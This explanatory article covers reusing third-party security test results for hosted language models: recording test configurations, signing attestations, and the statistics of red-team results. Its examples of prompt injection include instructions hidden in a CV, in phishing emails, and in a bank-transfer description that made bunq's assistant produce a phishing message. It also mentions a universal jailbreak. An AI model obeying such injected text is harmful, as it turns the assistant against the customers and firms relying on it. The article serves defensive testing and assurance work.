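# Reusing third-party security test results for hosted language models

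## Why applications rely on other people's security tests of a model

A hosted language model runs on someone else's servers, and other software reaches it through a network interface (an API). Many companies build applications on such models without holding a copy of one. When their developers want to know how well a model stands up to attack, they often rely on a security test that the company behind the model or an outside specialist has already run. A result that a developer takes over without repeating the test is an inherited result. Relying on inherited results affects many people because most people meet AI through banks, news sites and other firms that deploy a model someone else built, as Miriam Vogel of EqualAI points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

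### The parts of an application

The model provider is the company that trained the model. The host is the company whose servers run it, which may be the provider, a cloud platform or a reseller. The downstream developer builds the application. An independent tester is an organisation outside these companies that tests the model. For example, the European online bank bunq has a support assistant, Finn, that runs on Claude, according to Anthropic's *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude*. AWS's *How bunq handles 97% of support with Amazon Bedrock* presents the same assistant as using Amazon's cloud service for language models. Anthropic is then the provider, Amazon the host and bunq the downstream developer.

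Each time a customer writes to an assistant like this, the application sends the model a block of text, which is the model's only input. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), a study of the models inside AI agents, divides this text into a chat history and a list of tool definitions. Each message in the history has a role, such as system, user or tool response. The system message, or system prompt, holds the developer's standing instructions. Tools are functions that the model can ask the application to run, such as looking up a payment. The model returns text, a tool call or both. If it returns a tool call, the application's own code runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again, until a stopping rule ends the loop. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the application sends the whole history every time.

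Filters are separate programs that screen the text going into or coming out of the model. Providers run some of their own, as Bazinska and colleagues note, and hosts and developers can add more. A tester therefore attacks a particular combination of model version, system prompt, filters, tools and settings, called the tested configuration. The test record is a structured account of what the tester examined, how, when and with what result.

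A hypothetical bank illustrates the position of many developers. Its support assistant reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. The bank accesses the model through a cloud host and has chosen a dated snapshot, which is a fixed release with its own identifier. It could have chosen an alias, which is a model name that the provider or host can point to a newer snapshot at any time. The bank has not run its own attacks on the model and relies on the report of an independent tester, also hypothetical, who counted 0 successful attacks in 520 prompts.

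### What the testers try

Bazinska and colleagues distinguish security, which concerns what an adversary can make an agent do in its actual setting, from the wider field of safety, which also covers problems such as toxic or unreliable answers. Security testers most often try two kinds of attack.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break the rules its provider or developer has set. The US standards agency NIST describes machine learning experts developing jailbreaks to make a model answer malicious requests. The attacker is normally the user, who types the jailbreak directly into the conversation.

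Prompt injection exploits the mixing of a developer's instructions with text from elsewhere. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's screening system that reads a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker writes text that the model later reads but doesn't use the application. In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the model as its user. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, without the strict separation of commands and data that a database can enforce. David C doubts that anyone will ever completely eliminate this weakness.

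Attackers already use prompt injection in email. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* described messages that carried an ordinary lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. The security company Barracuda, which analysed the messages, did not say how widespread they were. David C passes on the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. The invented bank breaks this rule because its assistant can pay out refunds while it reads mail from strangers, so the bank's security depends heavily on the tester's result of zero.

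A tester uses a harness, the test software and its environment, to deliver attacks and score the answers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the scoring rule counts as successful. The rate in the bank's report is 0%, but zero successes in 520 attempts does not prove that the true rate is zero. The rate also covers only weaknesses of the model. If the refund tool paid any account without checking who owned it, that would be an ordinary software flaw that testing the model alone would not reveal.

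### Why developers reuse results

Writers on AI testing most often give cost as the reason. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Repeating every run eight times to see how much the scores vary would cost roughly $320,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking is rising, to the point where independent and academic groups struggle to pay it. These figures come mostly from tests of ability, but security tests of agents are also expensive because they too need long runs and many repetitions.

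The cost argument is weaker for short prompts. Hugging Face lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $75 per million output tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), so 520 answers of a thousand tokens each would cost $39. The hypothetical bank could easily afford to send the tester's prompts again. Good attacks are much harder to obtain. Bazinska and colleagues gathered 194,331 unique attacks through a public game, which no single bank would run for one assistant. They used a game because fixed lists of attacks don't fit a particular application or adapt to its defences.

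Reusing test results also avoids duplicated work. Hugging Face describes a leading laboratory, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying for overlapping runs on overlapping models, with almost none of them leaving detailed outputs that the next team could use. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format and a public collection meant to end this duplication. By its conservative estimate, reproducing the runs already in the collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

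Some testers also get access that no customer can buy. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. They received versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, documents on how the safeguards work, and the filters' live scores. With these, a tester can find out whether an attack failed because the model refused or because a filter caught it, which a developer with an ordinary account usually cannot do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone confined to the commercial version faces guardrails that can hide what the model can do, and usage limits that may leave too few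 answers for sound statistics.

That advantage is unreliable because providers grant access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of the UK institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Some testers told Axios that they now get days of access instead of weeks, often through one rate-limited connection shared with other testers. The non-profit SecureBio agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). At least 20 are often necessary, according to a voluntary standard for such work. These limits also affect any developer who reuses the results, and the developer may not learn of them unless the tester wrote them down.

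### Digests and signatures

A test report usually passes through several hands before a developer reads it. One cryptographic tool that helps to show it arrived intact is the digest, a short string computed from a file with a hash function. NIST's *message digest* entry gives "digital fingerprint" as a synonym. The function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, and NIST requires that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. If a single figure in the report changes, so does the digest. If the tester publishes the digest on its own website, the developer can compute the digest of its copy and compare the two. A match shows that the files are identical, but not who wrote them. The developer can't use a digest to check the model itself, because the model's files never leave the host's servers.

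A digital signature identifies who issued a test report. The tester computes the signature over the report with a secret key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. NIST's *Digital Signatures* page lists two assurances, that the claimed signer did sign and that nobody has altered the information since. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, which makes it hard for the signer to disown the report later. An attestation is a signed statement by a named party that something is true of an identified object. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry AI security coalition CoSAI, includes a model's test score among the things a party can attest, and several formats exist for such signed records. A signature doesn't show that the claim is true, so a reader first decides whether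 to trust the author, then checks the signature, and withdraws that trust if the claim turns out to be false.

### Five questions about an inherited result

A developer who wants to rely on somebody else's test has five questions to answer:

1. Is the record authentic?
2. Does the test support its claim?
3. Is the running model the tested one?
4. Does the result carry over to this application?
5. Is it still current?

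A yes to any four leaves the fifth open.

Suppose the hypothetical bank received its report as an unsigned PDF from a reseller. Even if the tester ran a sound test last month, on the right snapshot served by the same host, with an assistant much like the bank's, the bank cannot tell whether somebody has since changed 12 successful attacks to 0 in the PDF. CoSAI warns of the same kind of gap inside a provider, where a malicious insider could tamper with a model after training but before publication.

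A genuine record can come from a bad test. Hugging Face recounts that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of an airline customer service benchmark. The same fault would be worse in a security test, because an assistant that never opens an email or calls a tool resists every attack. If a broken harness had produced the bank's 0 in 520 this way, checking the signature, the model snapshot, the similarity of the applications and the date would not have revealed the fault. Such a test lacks construct validity, which *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) explains as whether an evaluation measures the concept it purports to measure.

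A model's name is not enough to identify the system that is running. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three openly available models on tests with published results and compared the individual answers. On one test, the published answers from the Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the new runs produced text and scored slightly above zero. They attributed the difference to how the models had been served. So a test run through the provider's own API would not establish how the snapshot behaves at the bank's cloud host, even if the test were recent and careful and used the bank's exact system prompt and tools. Readers often cannot tell whether there is such a difference, because the platform that ran the model is missing or marked unknown in 98% of the result rows that Batzner and colleagues collected.

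An application can introduce risks of its own, as happened at the bank bunq. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their company, Blue41, sent a customer a €0.02 transfer with instructions in the description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, bunq's assistant, Finn, read the description and produced a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. Guardrails were in place, but the text looked harmless on its own. Even a genuine, careful and recent test of the exact model behind Finn would have missed this weakness unless the tester had thought of using payment descriptions for an attack. Blue41 and bunq later confirmed together that the bank's changes had removed the weakness. Alex Mallen of the research non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results hold outside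 test conditions (external validity).

A test result can become outdated even when the report is sound and covers the right system. Government testers working with Anthropic found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many different requests, which got past the company's standard detection. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards. A signed, competent report from the week before that discovery, covering the same model with the same filters in the same application, would have described the known attacks correctly but been out of date a week later, before anyone had changed the service. Choosing a dated snapshot, as the invented bank did, doesn't protect against this, because attackers can find new methods that work on an unchanged model.

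## Recording, signing and storing a test result

At the end of a test run, the tester has a log of attacks, answers and scores. Other developers can rely on the result only if the tester records the tested configuration, signs the record and stores it where the developers' software can find it.

### What goes into the record

A score reported without its test conditions is hard to reuse because the same model can score differently under different conditions. Testers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU, and Batzner and colleagues attribute the difference to the harnesses. An attack success rate depends on even more conditions. A filter that the tester left on, or a system prompt that warned the model about hostile emails, could make a weak model look strong.

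The EvalEval Coalition and Hugging Face each launched a public system for recording test results in February 2026, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. The coalition's system is Every Eval Ever, the shared format of Batzner and colleagues. Hugging Face, whose website (the Hub) hosts openly available models and datasets, launched Community Evals. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a Community Evals entry as a short text file that must give only the benchmark, the task within it and the score. The date, the source and notes such as "no-tools" are optional. An Every Eval Ever record is a longer file that covers one test run and is written in JSON, a plain-text format made up of named fields. It has blocks for who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores. A companion file can hold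 every prompt and answer.

The table lists what a developer needs to know before reusing a security test, with invented entries for the hypothetical bank's report. The last column shows where each item goes in Every Eval Ever. Items without their own field go in its free-form "additional details" section.

| Item | Entry in the bank's example | Place in Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | P-large-2026-06-10 | Model information |
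| Host and region | Cloud host C, eu-central | Inference platform; region in additional details |
| System prompt | Sample support assistant, full text attached | Prompt template |
| Filters | Host's input filter on, no output filter | Additional details |
| Tools | Read email, send reply (both simulated) | Available tools |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 1,000 tokens per answer | Generation settings |
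| Harness | Name and version number | Evaluation library |
| Attack budget | 520 fixed prompts, one attempt each | Sample count and run limits |
| Scoring rule | Success = the assistant sends the reply the attacker asked for | Metric settings |
| Dates | Test on 7–9 September 2026, record created on 14 September | Evaluation and retrieval times |
| Who ran it, who paid | Independent tester, paid by the model provider | Source information; payer in additional details |

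The temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. The bank learns from the tools entry that the tester's assistant could send replies but could not pay refunds. It could not have learned this from the figure of 0 in 520.

Some of these entries are easy to get wrong. A tester who sends attacks to an alias should record the snapshot that answered. Every Eval Ever's converter for logs from Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's test software, can take the model's name from the answers, so a test addressed to gpt-4o-mini can be recorded under the dated name gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. Batzner and colleagues mark an unknown setting as missing instead of filling in a default. This matters for filters, because if an unknown filter were recorded as "none", readers would conclude that the model resisted the attacks by itself, when a filter may have blocked them.

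Every Eval Ever requires the date the record was created but not the date of the test. For a security result, the test date matters more, because a record created in September from a January test can make the test look more recent than it is. The format also labels the tester's relationship to the model's developer, with values such as first party and third party. The bank's tester counts as a third party even though the model provider paid for the work, so the record needs a separate entry for who paid.

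The tester may not want to publish its 520 attack prompts, which might still work on other models. It can keep the companion file private and put only the file's digest and number of rows in the record. If an auditor later asks to see the file, the digest shows whether it is the original.

### How complete published records are

Few published records are nearly this detailed. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, it checked for the few settings anyone would need to rerun the test: the temperature and maximum answer length, plus the harness, plan and limits for agent tests. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations, and every agent test lacked both the plan and the limits. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the model's developer and an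 outsider had reported results. The developers' entries included none of these settings, and the outsiders' included 16.6% of them on average.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers had nothing to compare it with. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

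The 96.5% probably overstates how careless testers are. The audit draws on the Every Eval Ever collection, about 71% of which comes from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. A paper may give its temperature in an appendix that was never copied into the record. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of their 31 source formats equal weight, 23% of records included the temperature, against about 6% of the combinations in the audit. But a developer whose software reads only the records still won't get a temperature that appears only in an appendix. The audit's checklist is also lenient for a security test, since a record could pass even if it omitted the filters, the system prompt and the host.

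### Turning the record into a signed statement

CoSAI sorts the claims that a party can sign about a model into three kinds. An integrity claim gives the digest of the model's files. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim states a property of the model, such as a benchmark score. The bank's tester makes a property claim, but the claim also needs the model's digest, because a rate of 0% is useless unless the reader knows which model it belongs to.

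CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity in model signing. At the first, a company signs the model as a single opaque object. At the second, it links signatures so that a reader can trace an adapted model back to the original. At the third, it signs structured information about the model's development and properties, which software can check against a policy. A signed test record belongs to the third level, but it still depends on the model digest from the first, and the customer of a hosted model cannot compute that digest.

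The open-source project in-toto provides a common format for such claims. According to its *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject and a predicate. The subject lists the things the claim is about, each with a required digest and an optional name. The predicate holds the claim, and a separate field identifies its type so that software can read it.

One of the existing predicate types is for test results. in-toto gives it six fields: an overall result, the configuration, a link, and lists of the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. The security company Xygeni describes its purpose as expressing the results of tests in software supply chains. That suits ordinary software tests, which either pass or fail, but there is no field for an attack success rate, an attack budget or a scoring rule. The tester could define a new type, or it could keep the existing one and put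 the details in a separate file. The second solution needs nobody's agreement, and the bank's record could look like this:

```json
{
  "_type": "Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "model-id.json",
      "digest": { "sha256": "41d0..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "test-result/v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [
      { "name": "test-record.json",
        "digest": { "sha256": "b7e2..." } },
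      { "name": "system-prompt.txt",
        "digest": { "sha256": "0c95..." } }
    ],
    "passedTests": ["email-injection-520"],
    "failedTests": []
  }
}
```

The digests are invented and shortened. In practice, both type names are full web addresses. The file test-record.json contains the entries from the table and the figure of 0 in 520, and model-id.json identifies the model.

A single signature over this statement protects all the files listed in it. If a reseller changed 12 successful attacks to 0 in test-record.json, the file's digest would no longer match the one in the statement. If the reseller also changed the digest in the statement, the signature would no longer be valid.

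CoSAI advises model producers to sign as early as possible, and the same advice suits test records. If the harness signs the record as soon as the run ends, the tester's staff can't change the figures unnoticed before the report goes out.

### The envelope, the signer and the log

The tester next puts the statement into an envelope, which carries the signature. The usual format is DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* gives its layout, which for the bank's record would be:

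```json
{
  "payload": "(the statement, in Base64)",
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
  "signatures": [
    { "keyid": "tester-2026", "sig": "(the signature)" }
  ]
}
```

Base64 encodes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The signature covers both the payload and its type. Sigstore's *package dsse* specifies the signed string as the word DSSEv1, the length of the type, the type, the length of the payload and the payload, separated by spaces. For the bank's record the string begins `DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json`, because the type is 28 characters long. The lengths fix the boundary between type and payload, so an attacker cannot move text from one to the other. Signing the type also prevents anyone from passing off the same bytes as another kind of document.

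The signature doesn't cover the key's name, `keyid`, so an attacker could change it. Sigstore therefore labels it an unauthenticated hint. The bank's software may use it to find the right key faster, but should accept only keys or identities the bank has approved.

Traditionally, the tester guards a secret key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign false reports. CoSAI gives the SolarWinds attack as an example of this kind of risk. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues short-lived certificates instead. The tester logs in, for instance with a company account, and receives a certificate that links this identity to a new key for a few minutes. The tester signs the record and deletes the key. The bank checks the certificate for the tester's identity, so it doesn't need to keep a list of keys. GitHub's *actions/attest*, a tool for signing the products of automated software builds,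 uses these certificates.

The certificate has expired by the time the bank reads the record, so the bank needs evidence that the tester signed before it expired. A transparency log, a list of signing events that its operator can add to but cannot edit without being detected, can provide this evidence. Sigstore's *in-toto Type Data Documentation* covers a type of log entry for in-toto attestations. The tester can also watch the log for records that somebody else has signed in its name. However, a public entry may reveal the test before the provider has fixed what the tester found. GitHub uses a private instance of Sigstore for private projects.

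### The missing digest

The subject of a statement about a downloadable model is easy to identify. Under OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, the publisher computes a digest of each of the model's files and signs a list of these digests. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the digests and compare them with the list. A digest of the list can identify the whole model in other documents, including test records.

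Neither the bank nor a tester who attacks the model through an API has the model files, so neither can compute a digest of them. In-toto requires a digest and matches subjects by digest alone, so writing the snapshot's name in the statement is not enough. The tester can use a digest that the provider publishes, one that the provider discloses only to the tester, or a digest of the model's identifier.

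Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes that providers sign and publish a digest of each model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. For a very large model, the provider would compute one digest per layer and combine them. If a host compressed the model to run it more cheaply, the digest would change, so Sharif adds a second signed record that links the compressed version to the original. With a published digest, the bank could confirm that the test record and the provider's announcement referred to the same weights. However, it would have to trust the provider's digest, and it could not tell whether the host had loaded those weights, a problem that hardware attestation addresses. The digest would also not cover the system prompt or the filters. Publishing it would reveal nothing usable about the weights themselves, but would expose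 every unannounced change to them, which providers might not welcome, although customers would.

The bank's record uses the model's identifier instead. The tester writes one line into model-id.json and computes the digest of that small file:

```json
{"provider":"P","snapshot":"P-large-2026-06-10","host":"C","region":"eu-central"}
```

The bank can create the same line from its own settings, compute the same digest and find the record without the provider's help. Both sides must agree on the exact spelling and order, because "EU-central" would produce a different digest. A more serious weakness is that the digest identifies only a name, so it would still match if the host replaced the weights behind that name. If the line used an alias instead of the snapshot, every routine update would change the weights without changing the digest.

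A provider that refuses to publish a digest might still disclose it to a tester in confidence, much as Anthropic has given government institutes access that no customer gets. The tester would sign a full statement about the weights, keep it private, and give customers a second statement that uses the identifier. If the bank later suspected a change, the tester could ask the provider for the current digest and compare it with the old one. This could reveal a change that the identifier would not show, but only if the tester asked and the provider answered honestly, and the bank could not check any of this.

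The identifier is the only one of these solutions that the bank and its tester can use today. It is enough to find the right record, but it cannot show that the model is unchanged. A statement can have several subjects, so the tester could add a digest of the weights once a provider publishes one.

### Storing records apart from applications

Keeping the tester's record in a separate store lets the bank's application fetch the current version each time, and lets the tester correct or withdraw it in one place. If the bank instead kept a copy inside the application's code, corrections would be harder, because many applications might hold copies and the tester wouldn't know where they were. Someone with access to the code could also replace a new, unfavourable record with an older one, and checking the signature wouldn't reveal the change because the older record's signature is also valid.

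Software companies already store attestations this way. Gradle, which makes build tools, describes a product that generates attestations, optionally signs them and keeps them in a storage service such as Amazon S3. GitHub uploads them to its own service. CoSAI similarly prefers to keep a model's signature in a separate file, because building signatures into every model format would be impractical.

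The choice of store also determines who can suppress a result. Every Eval Ever never changes a record after accepting it and handles errors through explicit corrections and retractions. It keeps contradictory results, such as the two scores for LLaMA 65B, side by side. Community Evals keeps scores in the model's repository, which the model's author controls. Anyone can propose a score, and the change history shows who altered what and when. However, the author can close the proposal or hide the result, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). This is a serious drawback for security tests, because the author often has the most to lose from a bad result.

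Many hosted models have no repository on the Hub. The EvalEval Coalition's tool for copying records from Every Eval Ever to Community Evals leaves these models out. It also handles only four benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The bank's record would therefore have no place in Community Evals even if the model provider were willing to display it.

### Checking records automatically

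The bank's software can do most of the checking. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for grading how securely a piece of software was built, sets out a series of checks for one of its own types of attestation. Adapted to the bank's record, the procedure is:

1. Create model-id.json from the application's actual settings, compute its digest and fetch the records with that subject.
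2. Check the envelope's signature against the testers that the bank has approved.
3. Confirm that the subject's digest matches and that the predicate type is the expected one.
4. Fetch test-record.json, check its digest, and compare the result, date, filters and tools with the bank's policy.

CoSAI recommends checking a model's attestations as close as possible to the moment of use. For the bank, this means repeating the procedure whenever it deploys a new version of the assistant or switches to another snapshot.

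*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes automating the decision as well, using a promotion gate, a program that examines a model before it enters a company's trusted systems. The gate verifies the signed claims, checks that they belong to the model's digest, scans the files, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and comes in a file format that can run code during loading. The gate quarantines the model and logs which claims are missing and what the team would have to do about them. If a trial run in an isolated environment then produces suspicious behaviour, such as unexpected network connections, the gate can block the model.

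The bank could put a similar gate in front of changes to its assistant's configuration. The gate would let through a snapshot with a satisfactory record, hold one without a record until a person reviews it, and reject one with a failed test. Tan and colleagues designed their gate for files that a company downloads, so the bank's version would again have to identify the model by name. Their position paper sets out how to measure the gate's coverage, delays and false alarms, but reports no results yet.

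One party can also do the checking for many. Suppose the bank runs nine customer service applications on the same snapshot. Its security department could check the tester's record once and sign a verification summary, an SLSA format for stating that somebody has checked a subject against a policy. The nine applications then need to check only the summary. It names the verifier, subject, policy and outcome, and can include the digests of the records that the verifier examined. It also identifies the resource that the check was for, so that an approval for customer service isn't mistaken for an approval for an assistant that trades shares. SLSA makes the time of the check optional, but the bank should insist on it because security results age quickly.

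A summary can also keep details confidential. SLSA provides this option for software producers who don't want to reveal how they build their products. A tester could use it to withhold its attack prompts, or the digest that a provider had disclosed in confidence, but people who rely on the summary then can't examine the evidence themselves. SLSA warns that a summary gives no protection if someone, such as a malicious insider, has compromised the verifier. It also requires users to accept only particular combinations of signer and verifier. The format's standard levels describe the security of the build process, so a summary of security tests would need custom values, which SLSA permits.

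### What is in use and what is still a proposal

Signing is established for software and has begun to spread to downloadable models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OpenSSF Model Signing to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

Signed records of attacks on AI applications are also available commercially. Akka's *Signed evidence* describes a tool that produces a DSSE envelope with an in-toto statement after every run. The statement includes the versions of the attack dataset and scoring rules, the application build under test, the model's name and a digest of the final report. This is quite close to the bank's record, though the listed contents don't include a digest of the model's weights. Customers must ask Akka for access, and the company warns that the tool may change without notice.

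Other parts are less mature. The in-toto project says its attestation framework is still under development. Red Hat's *Provenance and attestations* lists built-in predicate types in the Sigstore tool cosign for vulnerability scans and software inventories but none for test results, so a tester has to enter the type's address by hand. Hugging Face calls its system for evaluation results a work in progress.

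The promotion gate and Sharif's scheme for publishing digests of weights are both still proposals. Sharif submitted the scheme as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The March 2026 version was set to expire on 2 October 2026.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows the bank that the tester, or someone who controls the tester's key or account, signed exactly this record, but the record may still be false. CoSAI similarly notes that signing a model does not guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness.

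A signed report doesn't prove that a test run took place, though vendors' descriptions can suggest that it does. Akka presents its attestation as proof of the run for compliance reviews, but the attestation is signed with the key that the customer's own build system uses for releases. A company that wanted to deceive its auditor could use that key to sign a report of a run that never happened. An independent tester's signature is more trustworthy because the tester usually has less reason to lie.

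The label "verified" also has more than one meaning. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, it means that a result was submitted through the organisation's own Hugging Face account. On Hugging Face's model pages, it means that the evaluation ran on the company's computing service with Inspect AI. Neither label would reveal a badly designed test, but Hugging Face's is stronger evidence because it makes it much harder to pass off an invented score. The coalition's checkmark only makes it harder to impersonate the submitting organisation.

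## Judging what a test result shows about the model tested

After the hypothetical bank checks the signature, it must still determine what 0 successes in 520 attempts show about the model and how much to trust whoever counted the successes.

### What zero successes rule out

Suppose that every attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding and that no attempt affects another. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all 520 fail with probability (1 − *p*)^520. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

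```
(1 − p)^520 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057
```

The bound is therefore about 0.57%, or one attack in 174. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one success. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation (0.58%). The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the bank can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, for example, because all 520 attempts against a model with that rate would fail about 7% of the time.

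Anyone can email the bank as often as they like. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that they all fail is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 hostile emails below 5%, the true rate must be no more than about 0.005%. A tester would have to run about 58,000 attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

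### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that the 520 prompts are 520 separate pieces of evidence. Test authors often write a few dozen templates and paraphrase them, and a model that resists one version will probably resist the next. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect:

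```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
effective number of prompts = number of prompts / design effect
```

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family, and *ρ* measures how similar the outcomes within a family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the bank's prompts came in families of 25 with a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4, and the 520 prompts would give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound would rise to roughly 2%. This calculation is a rule of thumb, and Kaur recommends calculating a formal interval with a statistical model of the clustering.

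Sampling several answers per prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer more harmful than a fixed reference. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is what users encounter.

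Attackers' attempts aren't independent either. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 against strong prompt injections, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual rates are probably lower because some situations are easy to attack and others are very hard, so more attempts at a hard one achieve little.

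For the same reason, the figure of over 99% for the bank may be too high. But it could also be too low, because attackers can resend an email that works, and those who see the assistant's replies can improve the next email.

### How far a clean result should shift the odds

An upper bound shows which attack success rates a result makes implausible. Kaur instead compares two hypotheses to work out how much more a reader should believe that a model is safer after seeing a clean result. Attacks succeed at a rate *p* under the worse hypothesis and at half that rate under the better one. Kaur describes halving the rate as the reduction that safety reports most commonly claim.

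A clean result has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n* under the worse hypothesis and (1 − *p*/2)^*n* under the better one. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio:

```
likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n
new odds of the worse hypothesis = old odds × likelihood ratio
```

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 nearly rules out the worse hypothesis. At *p* = 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so 138 clean prompts halve the odds and 458 cut them tenfold. The bank's 520 prompts cut them about fourteenfold, so a reader who began with even odds would now give the worse hypothesis a probability of about 7%.

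At *p* = 0.1%, the same 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.77, which lowers the probability that the model is the worse one from 50% to about 44%. The change is small because either model would produce a clean result more often than not, the worse one 59% of the time and the better one 77%.

The table gives the number of clean, independent prompts that Kaur's formula requires, and the ratio that the bank's 520 prompts would achieve.

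| Rate under the worse hypothesis | Halve the odds | Cut them tenfold | Cut them a hundredfold | Ratio from 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 0.77 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 0.97 |

The reduction the bank should demand depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In Kaur's rule, the required ratio is 1 divided by the product of the starting odds and the harm of accepting an unsafe model relative to that of delaying a safe one. If the bank starts from even odds and thinks a wrong acceptance is a hundred times as harmful as a needless delay, it needs a ratio of 0.01. Its 520 prompts don't reach that ratio even at a rate of 1%.

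Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run. For rates below about 0.0014%, even that many clean prompts would not halve the odds. Kaur argues that at such rates testers should stop asking for larger prompt sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and goes back to a 1983 medical statistics paper. The weak points are the inputs. Kaur assumes the rates, because published estimates for leading models are sparse, and also assumes that trials are independent. A clean result puts no limit on the success rate of kinds of attack that the tester didn't include. The formula also compares only one model with a fixed alternative, and showing that one version is safer than another takes many more prompts.

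The choice of hypotheses matters most for the bank. The clean result shifts the odds fourteenfold from a 1% success rate towards 0.5%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at either rate, so the bank should not trust the model with refunds in either case.

### What a single success adds

If the tester had counted 1 success instead of 0, the ratio for the same two hypotheses would be 1.54 at *p* = 0.1%. That would shift the odds towards the worse model somewhat more than a clean result would have shifted them away from it. At *p* = 1% the ratio would be about 0.15, so one success in 520 would favour the better model, because the worse one would be expected to produce about five.

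Kaur concludes that above a rate of about 0.13%, a clean result of this size is stronger evidence than a single failure. The arithmetic is correct, but at 1% both results support the same conclusion, so this does not mean that a clean result outweighs a known weakness.

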